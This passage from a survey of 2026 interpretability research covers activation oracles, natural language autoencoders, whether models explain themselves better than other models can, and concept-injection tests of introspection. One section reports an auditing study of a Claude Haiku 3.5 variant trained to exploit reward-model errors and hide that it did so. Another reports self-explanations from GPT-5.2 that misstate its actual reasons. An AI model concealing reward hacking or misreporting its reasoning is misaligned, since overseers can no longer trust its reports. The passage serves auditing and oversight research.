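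In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, including Karvonen, accept most of this criticism but dispute the result on sycophancy, or answers that suit the user. Qwen oracles tend to answer "no" to everything, which gives 50% accuracy even if the probability of "yes" rises in the right cases. Bauer and colleagues therefore measured AUC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher "yes" score than a random negative one. The original oracle scored 0.83 on their version of the task, where chance is 0.5. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the same score for a newer oracle on its own sycophancy test, and an average of 0.85 over five tests. The oracle's "yes" scores therefore contained the information, but a user who read only its yes or no answers would miss it.

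Bauer and colleagues also changed the training. They argue that many LatentQA questions are about details that an activation may not contain, which could teach the oracle to guess. For their own dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.

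Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of eleven tests, to measure progress. In one test, the oracle receives activations from identical words in different contexts, and its answer should change with the context. Together, the changes raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions produced the largest single gain. Doubling the strength of the injected vector improved the score for avoiding hallucinations from 79% to 85%. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. They credit part of the gain to feeding the oracle five adjacent layers at once, but *Building Better Activation Oracles* states in its abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, that using several layers brought no substantial improvement.

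Users can filter out many false answers by asking the same question repeatedly and keeping an answer only if most of the responses agree. On Taboo, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but fewer than a fifth of the cases remained. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) likewise found that agreement among twenty answers best predicted whether a free-text answer was correct.

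The most informative comparison is between an oracle and a copy of the model that receives the same training but reads the text instead of the activations. This copy computes the same kind of activations as it reads. Bauer and colleagues ran this comparison once, early in the project, and the two performed similarly, but they do not consider the result reliable enough to be strong evidence. If the result holds, an oracle could still show which activation contains a piece of information, but it would be no better for monitoring than a model trained to read the transcript. On narrow tasks, their oracles matched linear probes but never significantly outperformed them.

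### Natural language autoencoders

A question can also suggest its own answer. If an investigator asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, an oracle may say yes because the idea is plausible. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the questions, and with them the need for correct answers during the main stage of training. Their system has two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer V receives an activation h in place of one token's embedding and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor R, which has only the layers up to the one that produced h, reads the description and outputs a vector. Training minimises the average squared distance between this vector and the original:

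L = E ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is a sample from V(h)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report fidelity as the fraction of variance explained. With h̄ as the average activation, it is

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Training has two stages:

1. Unmodified copies produce nonsense, so Claude Opus 4.5 first reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.
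2. The two modules then train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Gradients can't pass through a choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with −‖h − R(z)‖² as the reward for each description. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style of the first stage. The FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

For Gemma 3 27B, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

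Because the system also turns text into activations, an experimenter can edit a description and test the effect. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. The couplet then ended with the new rhyme in about half the attempts. The edit could have only made the word "mouse" more likely, so they ran a second experiment in which the edit didn't name the outcome. A system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually wrote an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*,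 accept that the model's internal state influenced its choice of number. They point out that this state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward a particular output, since each would respond to the edit in the same way.

The auditing test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of errors in reward models, which score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit these errors and hide that it was doing so. An investigating agent succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting documented errors. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a success rate of 12% to 15% for agents with the autoencoder and no training data, and under 3% for agents with other interpretability tools. The choice of layer mattered, since explanations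 from autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models. The paper also extended an earlier grading rule to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which seems reasonable but makes the rates hard to compare with earlier work. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the documents, often found the study almost at once, and the autoencoder did not help them. Agents that could search all the training data mostly looked in the later stages instead, and the autoencoder raised their success rate.

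In such games, someone has trained a single secret into the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested a more ordinary use, predicting how an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Three activation-based tools, including an autoencoder, gave no improvement over reading the transcript. The cause appeared explicitly in the autoencoder's output in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

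### Reconstruction and truth

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions contain many false statements. In the couplet experiment, the descriptions quoted an earlier line that did not exist. For a text about Korean historical records, one description contained the false claim that the text named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and check important findings by other means. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

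The objective explains how this can happen. Suppose that the description so far leads the reconstructor to a vector that misses the activation by e, and that one more clause would move this vector by d. The squared error becomes

‖e − d‖² = ‖e‖² − 2 e·d + ‖d‖²

This is smaller than before whenever 2 e·d > ‖d‖², whether or not the clause is true. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle may move the vector in the right direction, toward Korean court history, and so be rewarded. A true clause that barely moves the vector gets almost no reward. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones on average, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual sentences.

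Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying a state from explaining it. A false description can still identify something, as when a very tall man's friends call him Tiny. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports the distinction with results from Chalnev, who independently built a similar system. It reports that the system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good, and linear probes classified the same activations better. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests individual claims by reversing each one and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets. In some cases the reconstruction depended on a claim's wording even though the claim was false.

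A false statement in a description could also come from a private code between the two modules, but there is little sign of one. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

One remedy is to add a language-model judge that rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones, as Bazzani and Mossing (2026) did in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Fifty further steps of training with this judge made the claims substantially more accurate. Using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague, presumably because vague claims are less likely to be penalised. The judge can check claims about the text but not claims about the model's reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training can make the descriptions less useful. Descriptions of how Qwen3-8B was solving a maths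 problem improved for the first 100 steps and then got worse, while reconstruction kept improving.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the inversion explicit by first reconstructing the source text from the activation. A separate frozen model then answers questions about the reconstructed text, which anyone can inspect. The method recovers more of the source than earlier methods do, by up to 17 percentage points for its gist, but the source alone does not show what the model concluded from it.

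### How far the explainer is still the model

The open-model oracles use the same original weights to produce activations and to explain them. Karvonen and colleagues switch the LoRA adapter off while the model reads a text and produces activations, and on while the oracle answers. The explanation therefore comes from a changed copy of the model, which may have gained new abilities in training. Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several facts about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess nationalities might make that inference itself and report it as the model's own.

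In the Taboo auditing experiment, the oracle was trained from the original Gemma and explained the activations of fine-tuned versions of it. The original had never learned the secret words, so apart from lucky guesses, the oracle's correct answers must have come from the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) also reused autoencoders on lightly fine-tuned models without retraining them, and quality fell noticeably only for the largest model.

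In the test with the Oxford study, the autoencoder started from the altered Haiku. This is closer to self-interpretation, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the autoencoder's weights then contain implicit knowledge of the study. A description that names the study may combine a weak signal in the activation with a fact recalled from those weights, so it does not establish what the activation contained. An auditor may not mind, since the audited model had the knowledge either way.

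Bazzani and Mossing found a case that text inversion alone cannot explain. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group, a writer's native language or the period of a book. For almost all 32 phrasings, it did better with the autoencoder's descriptions of four to eight activations than with the text. They conclude that Qwen's activations contain knowledge that the model cannot report when asked. Another possible explanation is that the verbalizer learned during training to infer these attributes from cues in the activations. Pepper and colleagues' results with a frozen Llama suggest that some of the ability to read activations probably predates such training, but their test required naming a topic, which is much simpler than describing a model's reasoning.

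## Whether a model explains itself better than another model can

Privileged access is the advantage a model has in describing itself over an outside observer with comparable information. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger, which people can feel without watching their own behaviour, while others have to rely on outward signs such as a facial expression. To test for privileged access, researchers give the same evidence about a target model to two explainers, the target itself (or a copy) and a different model. If the target's explanations of itself are no more accurate than the other model's, the target is interpreting itself as it would any other model, and a developer might as well use whichever model is most capable.

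A correct self-report is not enough to pass this test. In an experiment by Comsa and Shanahan, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is. Song and colleagues later showed that such reports depend on the style of the sentence, which anyone can read, rather than on the setting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a further result that models estimate their own temperature no better than they estimate other models' temperatures.

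### Features, activations and interventions

Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran the most direct version of the test. They fine-tuned explainer models to answer three kinds of question about a fixed target:

- What does a given direction in activation space stand for?
- If an activation from another prompt replaces one in this prompt, does the target's answer change, and to what?
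- If someone removes a hint from a multiple-choice question, does the target's answer change, and to what?

For the first question, the explainers were trained on labelled sparse autoencoder features from the target model, Llama 3.1 8B. They received each feature's direction in place of a token embedding. Qwen3-8B and the 70-billion-weight Llama also used a trained linear map to convert the target's vectors into their own spaces.

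In the table, the feature score is a language model's rating of how well each description matches the label. The explainers were not trained on whole activations. The score for these is the correlation between where a direction is active in a text and where a separate model, given only the description, predicts it will be active. Both scores are scaled to 100. The last column compares the two models' activations on the same text.

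| Explainer | Features | Whole activations | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, map trained in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, map random at the start | 63.9 | 12.6 | |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five scales | 40.1 | 43.3 | |

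The target did better than Qwen and the much larger Llama, but no better than Llama 3 8B, which has the same architecture and very similar training. When Gemma 2 9B was the target, its chat version scored 57 on features, compared with 43 for the target and 34 for Llama. Any model whose activations resemble the target's therefore has the advantage, not only the target.

Qwen3-8B predicted the exact outcome of replacing its own activations 64% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B predicted the outcome for Qwen 54% of the time. When Llama was the target, Llama scored 49% and Qwen 42%. Much of this advantage does not come from reading the activation. When Belinda Li and colleagues trained Qwen without giving it the activation, it still scored 60% on itself, more than Llama's 54% with the activation.

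The gap was largest on the hint task, where the explainers received only text. Qwen was exactly right about itself 83% of the time, while Llama was exactly right about Qwen 58% of the time. With Llama as the target, Llama scored 64% and Qwen 57%. An explainer can solve this task by working out its own answer to the question without the hint. A copy of Qwen usually gives the same answer as Qwen, so it has an advantage even if it cannot inspect anything inside itself. Untrained Qwen scored only 9%, so it needed training to use that advantage.

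### What the text already gives away

Text inversion can also make an explainer seem well informed. Millicent Li and colleagues had compared Patchscopes with a model that reads the text, and they ran the same control on an explainer trained with Pan and colleagues' method. On the same six tasks, the explainer and the text reader both averaged 64% with Llama 3.1 8B. With Ministral 8B, the explainer averaged 61% and the text reader 68%. The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations and had an ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. This method also averaged 64%, so text inversion could account for the explainer's whole score.

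They also trained Ministral to read Llama's activations. It scored between 0% and 20% on the six tasks, while the Llama explainer scored between 30% and 83% using the same layer. The gap shows how well each model can read Llama's vectors. Even a gap this large is weak evidence that Llama has privileged access to itself, because the tasks require only information that is in the text.

Their experiments with invented people separated the explainer's knowledge from the target's. When the invented facts fitted the names, the explainer identified a person's country 72% of the time. After they shuffled the facts among the people and trained a new target on them, its accuracy fell to 3%. The explainer's answers matched the original facts more often than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it was mostly guessing from the names. In the reverse experiment, the explainer had learned about the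 people and the target had not. An explainer that relied only on the target would have had no facts to report, but this one was right 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Lucky guesses explain part of this, because each attribute had at most ten possible values.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found the same weakness in a different kind of test. Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two classes according to a model's activations, shown the model some labelled examples and asked it to classify new sentences. They took its success as evidence of introspection. But a simple classifier that used only the token embeddings, before any layer had run, did at least as well. When Singh and colleagues defined the classes by an arbitrary direction in activation space instead of a meaningful one, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing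 the more common class.

Sparse autoencoder features avoid this problem because a feature is not the activation of any one text, so there is no source text to recover. There is also evidence that activations contain information about a model that a question's text does not. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained linear classifiers to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. Classifiers using another model's activations generally did about as well as those using the target's, partly because models tend to fail on the same questions. On factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the target's activations gave an advantage of about 5%, but they gave none on maths questions.

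Choosing only these questions exaggerates the gap, because any sign of the other model's success then favors the wrong prediction. This exaggeration can occur only if activations contain such signs, so the result is still evidence that activations contain model-specific information. Ashuach and colleagues found that the advantage on factual questions appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, as they would expect if it came from recalling facts stored in the weights. But the classifier is separate from the model, so the model itself may be unable to report this information.

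### Predicting behaviour

Comparing a model's account of itself with another model's account of it became common after work by Binder and colleagues in 2024. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on the same behaviour. Song and colleagues found a contrary result when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

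Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations that models give without special training. A model receives a case, such as a patient's profile, and gives an answer and an explanation. A second model, the predictor, must then guess its answer to a similar case that differs in one or two features. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

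gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The predictors also came from other families. Self-explanations still did better, by 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 and up to 4.3 for GPT-5. The advantage was consistent but small, and the substituted explanations provided about nine-tenths of the gain.

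However, the outside models were explaining their own answers and had not studied the target. Suppose one model diagnoses heart disease mainly by age and another by chest pain. Each will tend to mention its own criterion, so its explanation will predict its behaviour better than the other's will. The explanations are therefore informative about the model, but an outsider who had seen many of its answers might do just as well. Models that reason in writing could also draw on their own reasoning text, although the Gemma models did not do so and still had an advantage.

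Some self-explanations are badly wrong. GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to have the car swerve into the men. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

When both explainers learn from the same evidence, the advantage often disappears. *Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 24,000 examples each of how edits to a prompt changed a target's behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could predict it, although Belinda Li and colleagues had found an advantage for the same pair with hints. The paper suggests that the effect may be fragile, or that models may need more data to learn more varied behaviour before any advantage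 appears. Another possibility is that a model can work out a one-letter answer in a single forward pass but cannot simulate a long response that way. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage, and the explainer's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining itself.

Fine-tuning complicates these comparisons because it changes the behaviour that the model has to predict. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that fine-tuning made a model's behaviour more typical of other models, so even a forecast averaged from several models became more accurate. Only improvement beyond the forecast's own gain can count as self-knowledge. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found a more encouraging effect in Qwen3-8B's explanations of how hints affected it. The explanations matched the model's behaviour after training better than its original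 behaviour, provided that at least 70% of the training labels agreed with its current behaviour. At 60% or below, they matched neither.

### Shared space or separate faculty

Singh and colleagues argue that even if a model explains its own activations better than other models can, this is little evidence of introspection. The model's layers already work in its own representational space, while another model must first learn to translate the vectors, so the advantage follows from the architecture and does not require a separate way of processing information. They compare introspection to reflection, a feature of some programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Every transformer uses its activations, but a model's report is introspective in their sense only if it relies on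 a representation that is about another of the model's internal states.

If this argument is right, a close relative should explain the target about as well as the target does, and better translation between activation spaces should help a more distant model. Belinda Li and colleagues found both. Llama 3 8B matched the target, and training the translation map in advance raised the largest Llama's score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. The lack of a shared space also accounts for Ministral's failure to interpret Llama's activations. But a shared space is not enough to produce good descriptions without training, since the untrained target scored far below the trained Qwen on features.

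The argument does not cover the hint task or the explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested, because neither involves passing vectors between models. Similar behaviour may matter there instead, since a model and its copy tend to answer in the same way. Singh and colleagues make a related point about Binder and colleagues' result. A model could compute the answer it would give and read the property off that answer, which gives it information that an outsider lacks but doesn't require it to represent its own states. Belinda Li and colleagues used only Qwen and Llama for the hint task. Testing a more closely related model would help show how much of the advantage comes from similar behaviour.

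A result by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues call the most carefully controlled positive finding, is harder to explain by similarity. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options, such as two condos, on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person gave random weights to five attributes, and the training examples showed the choices but not the weights. When asked about the weights in a separate conversation, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights they actually used. Before fine-tuning, the models' answers had almost no correlation with those weights.

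The models reported something true about themselves that was not in the prompt. The weights were random, so the models could not have inferred them from general knowledge of people's preferences, and no shared vector space is involved. Both groups note, however, that fine-tuning may have stored a fact about the preferences as well as the preferences themselves, and the models could recall that fact without monitoring any decision. An outsider who saw enough choices could also estimate the weights. The models have privileged access compared with an observer who sees only that conversation, but this is not evidence of a separate faculty.

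For many practical purposes, the explainer only needs to be compatible with the model it explains. Labelled features are expensive to produce, and Llama learned to describe its own features from far fewer of them than Qwen needed. With 0.8% of the training data, or 1,024 features per layer, Llama reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores on four measures, while Qwen reached between 24% and 66% of its own final scores, which were lower. Because a closely related model can do this too, an auditor who does not trust a new model could train an earlier version to explain it. But the earlier version shares much of the new model's knowledge, which makes it harder to tell whether an answer came from the activation or from the explainer's own memory.

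## Whether models notice concepts injected into their activations

Explainer models receive activations as input, but in the strictest kind of self-interpretation, a model reports on activations from the same forward passes that produce the report. Conversation alone can't show whether the report is accurate. A model that says it is thinking about the sea may be confabulating, and the user has no record of the activations to check the answer against.

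In October 2025, Lindsey published experiments on Claude models that use concept injection. The experimenter adds a steering vector for a known concept to the model's activations while it runs and asks whether it notices anything. Because the experimenter chose the concept, they can check the model's answer.

### The procedure

The main experiment has four steps:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about c", where c is a word, and record the activation h_c at a chosen layer just before the reply begins.
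2. Subtract the average activation for 100 other words, which leaves what is specific to c: v_c = h_c − average of h_b over the other words b.
3. Start a new conversation about injected thoughts and add the vector to the residual stream at the same layer, with strength α: h ← h + αv_c.
4. Run the same conversation without the vector, as a control.

In the new conversation, the experimenter tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so in half of the trials, then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The injection begins just before this question and continues through the answer. Lindsey used 50 words, such as "dust", "poetry" and "algorithms", and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept, without naming the concept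 before reporting the thought.

Two of Lindsey's conditions for introspective awareness are accuracy and grounding. Researchers can test accuracy because they know which concept they injected, and the control trials test grounding, meaning whether the report depends on the injection. The model must report the injection before or while naming the concept, so it can't have inferred the injection from reading the concept in its own output. The yes-or-no question gives only indirect evidence that the model registers the state before naming it, but an open question would give none. In an example from *qwen introspection*, a post about similar experiments, a Qwen model injected with "cat" and asked what it is thinking about replies that it is thinking about cats, which is ordinary steering.

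Injection strengths from different papers are not comparable. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found that concept vectors in Gemma 3 27B are about twenty times as long at layer 41 as at layer 21. They therefore scaled each vector to the length of the activation it is added to, as activation oracles do, so α = 0.2 adds a vector a fifth as long as the activation. Lindsey did not rescale the vectors, so α = 2 in that paper means adding twice the concept vector v_c.

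### Detecting and naming the concept

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models that Lindsey tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The best layer for Opus 4.1 was about two-thirds of the way through the network. Each combination of layer and strength had 50 trials, so 20% is about ten successes, which is consistent with a true rate from about 11% to 33%. Choosing the best combination also biases the figure upward. In 100 control trials, none of the models that Anthropic had released reported an injection.

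Injection strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. With weaker injections, the models usually reported nothing. With stronger ones, the concept took over the answer. For example, injecting "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me". In some failures, the vector still influenced what the model wrote. After an injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a later layer, the model began with a denial, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and then changed its answer to "yes". This did not count as a success because the model could have noticed the odd word in its own text.

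Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It noticed no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials. It also named things it had supposedly noticed in these trials, but a random direction has no known meaning to compare them with. The details that models add to correct reports, such as how intense the thought feels, can't be checked either, and Lindsey warns that they may be confabulated.

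A simpler explanation is that the vector makes the model more likely to mention the concept, and answering "yes" lets it do so. Lindsey changed the prompt so that the model could also talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of trials. The results depended much more on whether the prompt told the model what to look for. When the prompt asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept.

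Among the other Claude models, success did not depend strongly on general ability. Training after pretraining made a large difference. Models with only pretraining often reported injections in control trials, and none had more successes than false positives. Lindsey also tested unreleased variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals. Some variants of older models did better than the released versions, which suggests that the released versions had noticed injections but declined to report them. Other variants had many false positives.

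### What a 20% hit rate means

A hit rate means little without the false positive rate. For example, four models might each be tested on 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, and each report an injection in 20 of the injected trials.

| False positives in 100 controls | "Yes" answers that are right | "No" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 100 of 180 (56%) |
| 5 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 95 of 175 (54%) |
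| 20 | 20 of 40 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| 40 | 20 of 60 (33%) | 60 of 140 (43%) |

A model that answers "yes" in 20 of 100 trials with an injection and 20 of 100 without one is not detecting injections. It might still name the right concept in all 20 of its hits, because the injection makes the word for that concept more likely when the model completes its answer. Correct names therefore can't make up for a high false positive rate.

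Opus 4.1 is like the model with no false positives. Its "yes" is strong evidence of an injection, but its "no" is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. Its "yes" is less reliable where injections are rare, because its true false positive rate may be above zero. A model with a rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 100 control trials. Suppose that one conversation in 100 contains an injection. In 10,000 conversations, a model with a 20% hit rate would detect 20 of the 100 injections. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would also have 99 false positives, so only 17% of its "yes" answers would be right. With a rate of 3%, only 6% would be right.

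Control trials also miss one kind of bias, because they contain no vector. If the vector pushes a model toward "yes", the model can have many hits and no false positives without detecting anything. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found this bias in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how much an injection raised the score for "Yes" relative to "No" at 40 combinations of layer and strength. The increases were almost identical for a question about an injected thought and a question about whether humans can breathe underwater, with a correlation of 0.999. Lindsey had tested Opus 4.1 for this bias with 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and injection did not increase its "yes" answers.

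### Input text, intentions and control

Lindsey tested whether an injected concept overwrites what the model reads. He gave models a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and injected an unrelated concept, such as bread, at the sentence's tokens. In one prompt he asked the model to repeat the sentence exactly, and in another he asked what word it thought about while reading the sentence. A grader matched the second answer to one of ten words, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. All the models got both answers right at rates well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

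Lindsey does not find this very surprising, because attention could retrieve the sentence from early layers, where activations stay close to the text, and the concept from later layers, where they are more abstract. The result also depends on the prompt. Removing the words "Answer immediately" made the Opus models perform much worse.

The third experiment used prefills, in which a user writes the beginning of a model's reply and the model continues as if it had written those words itself. Lindsey showed models a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer, such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether they had meant to say that, the models typically called it an accident. Lindsey also reran the conversation with the vector for bread added to the model's activations on the earlier sentence. Opus 4.1 called the answer an accident less often in this case, and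 when it accepted the word as its own, it sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting the vector after the prefill did not have this effect.

The model therefore seems to compare the word with activations from before the reply, instead of judging only from the text whether "bread" was a likely answer. This is a natural use of information about its own states, and perhaps helps it resist users who attribute words to it that it didn't write. The comparison is also easy to fool, since the model had not chosen the word in either run. Injection worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the network, and had no effect at the layer that worked best in the first two experiments. A model may therefore do well on one of these tasks by using a mechanism that doesn't help with another.

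The last experiment tested whether models can control their activations. Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations aligned with the word's concept vector. The concept was stronger when models were told to think about the word than when they were told not to, but even in the second case it was usually stronger than the concepts of unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction. In Opus 4.1 the concept faded by the final layer, so it barely affected the output, while in the Claude 3 models it was still present there.

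All the models could do this, but Lindsey notes that it may not require introspection, since an instruction to think about aquariums could make attention carry the word forward. Anthropic's later *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns in Claude, each linked to a word, that the model can both report and change on request. Claude is less able to report patterns outside this set, so even a model that does well in these experiments may have access to only a small part of its activations.

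### Open models

Outside researchers can't inject concepts into Claude, so they have repeated the first experiment on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested a large Qwen model and a large Llama model on 821 concepts. Both reported many of the injections and had no false positives in 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But they often named the wrong concept, frequently "apple". The refusal-avoiding variant of Opus 4 also often named apples when Lindsey had injected nothing, so "apple" may be a default guess.

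Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested six models that accept images, and only Gemma 3 27B did well. With a plain grey image, it reported 44.7% of injections. In 34.7% of trials it also named the concept without claiming to see it in the image. It had only three false positives in 972 control trials. Choosing the layer and injection strength using 50 of the concepts did not inflate this result much, since the success rate was 38% on those concepts and 33% on 100 others. They also injected the same vectors but asked only for the first word that came to mind. Gemma gave the exact word in 3.3% of these trials, compared with 31.3% when asked about injected thoughts, so ordinary steering does not explain most of its correct answers. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injections but named the exact concept only 3.3% of the time.

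Gemma's success was fragile. When the image showed an unrelated object, the success rate fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. Doubling the injection strength to 0.4 increased how often Gemma claimed to see the injected concept from 23% to 51% of trials. With one rewording of the prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects when there was no injection, and named associations such as "temptation" for an apple.

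In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed the injected vector before asking the model about it. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers, and added the vector to layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first exchange with fixed text. When they then asked about the injection, its only trace was in the keys and values that attention had stored for those earlier tokens. The model therefore could not be reacting to a vector still acting on it or to strange text it had written.

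The experimenters recorded the probability that the next token would be "yes" instead of sampling answers. With a prompt like Lindsey's, injection raised this probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added a document that explained how attention gives a model access to earlier activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% with injection, but only to 0.8% without it. A user who sampled answers with the original prompt would almost always have seen "no" and might have concluded that the model noticed nothing.

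The logit lens, which turns a middle layer's activation directly into next-token probabilities, showed the signal appearing around layer 48. Between layers 58 and 62, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100%, but the last two or three layers reduced it sharply. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model to deny having unusual abilities, but they did not test this.

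They also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine. They scored its answers by mutual information, which is 0 bits for guessing and 3.17 bits for a perfect score. The explanatory document raised the score from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best of 24 prompts reached 1.66. With that prompt, the model identified programming 99.9% of the time but never identified cats or bread. Random noise could not produce this pattern, so information about the concept had survived. The model may still not have recognised the concept as injected, since mutual information was highest with a prompt that left detection at chance.

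Other results make it harder to decide what the model had noticed. Injection hardly affected its answers to questions with obvious answers, but it changed the probability of "yes" by up to 26 percentage points for questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In some conditions, this change was larger than the change for questions about injection. The model also did about as well when it was falsely told that its weights had been fine-tuned to favour a concept as when the injection was described correctly. A vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient worked well with every document tested, and best with meaningless filler text. But a model could answer that question from the concept alone, without noticing anything unusual.

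The document did not have the same effect on every model. It lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reran a year of such experiments on many models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection in open models, and that researchers with access to the strongest closed models now have to show that those models are different.

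### Asking where the injection is

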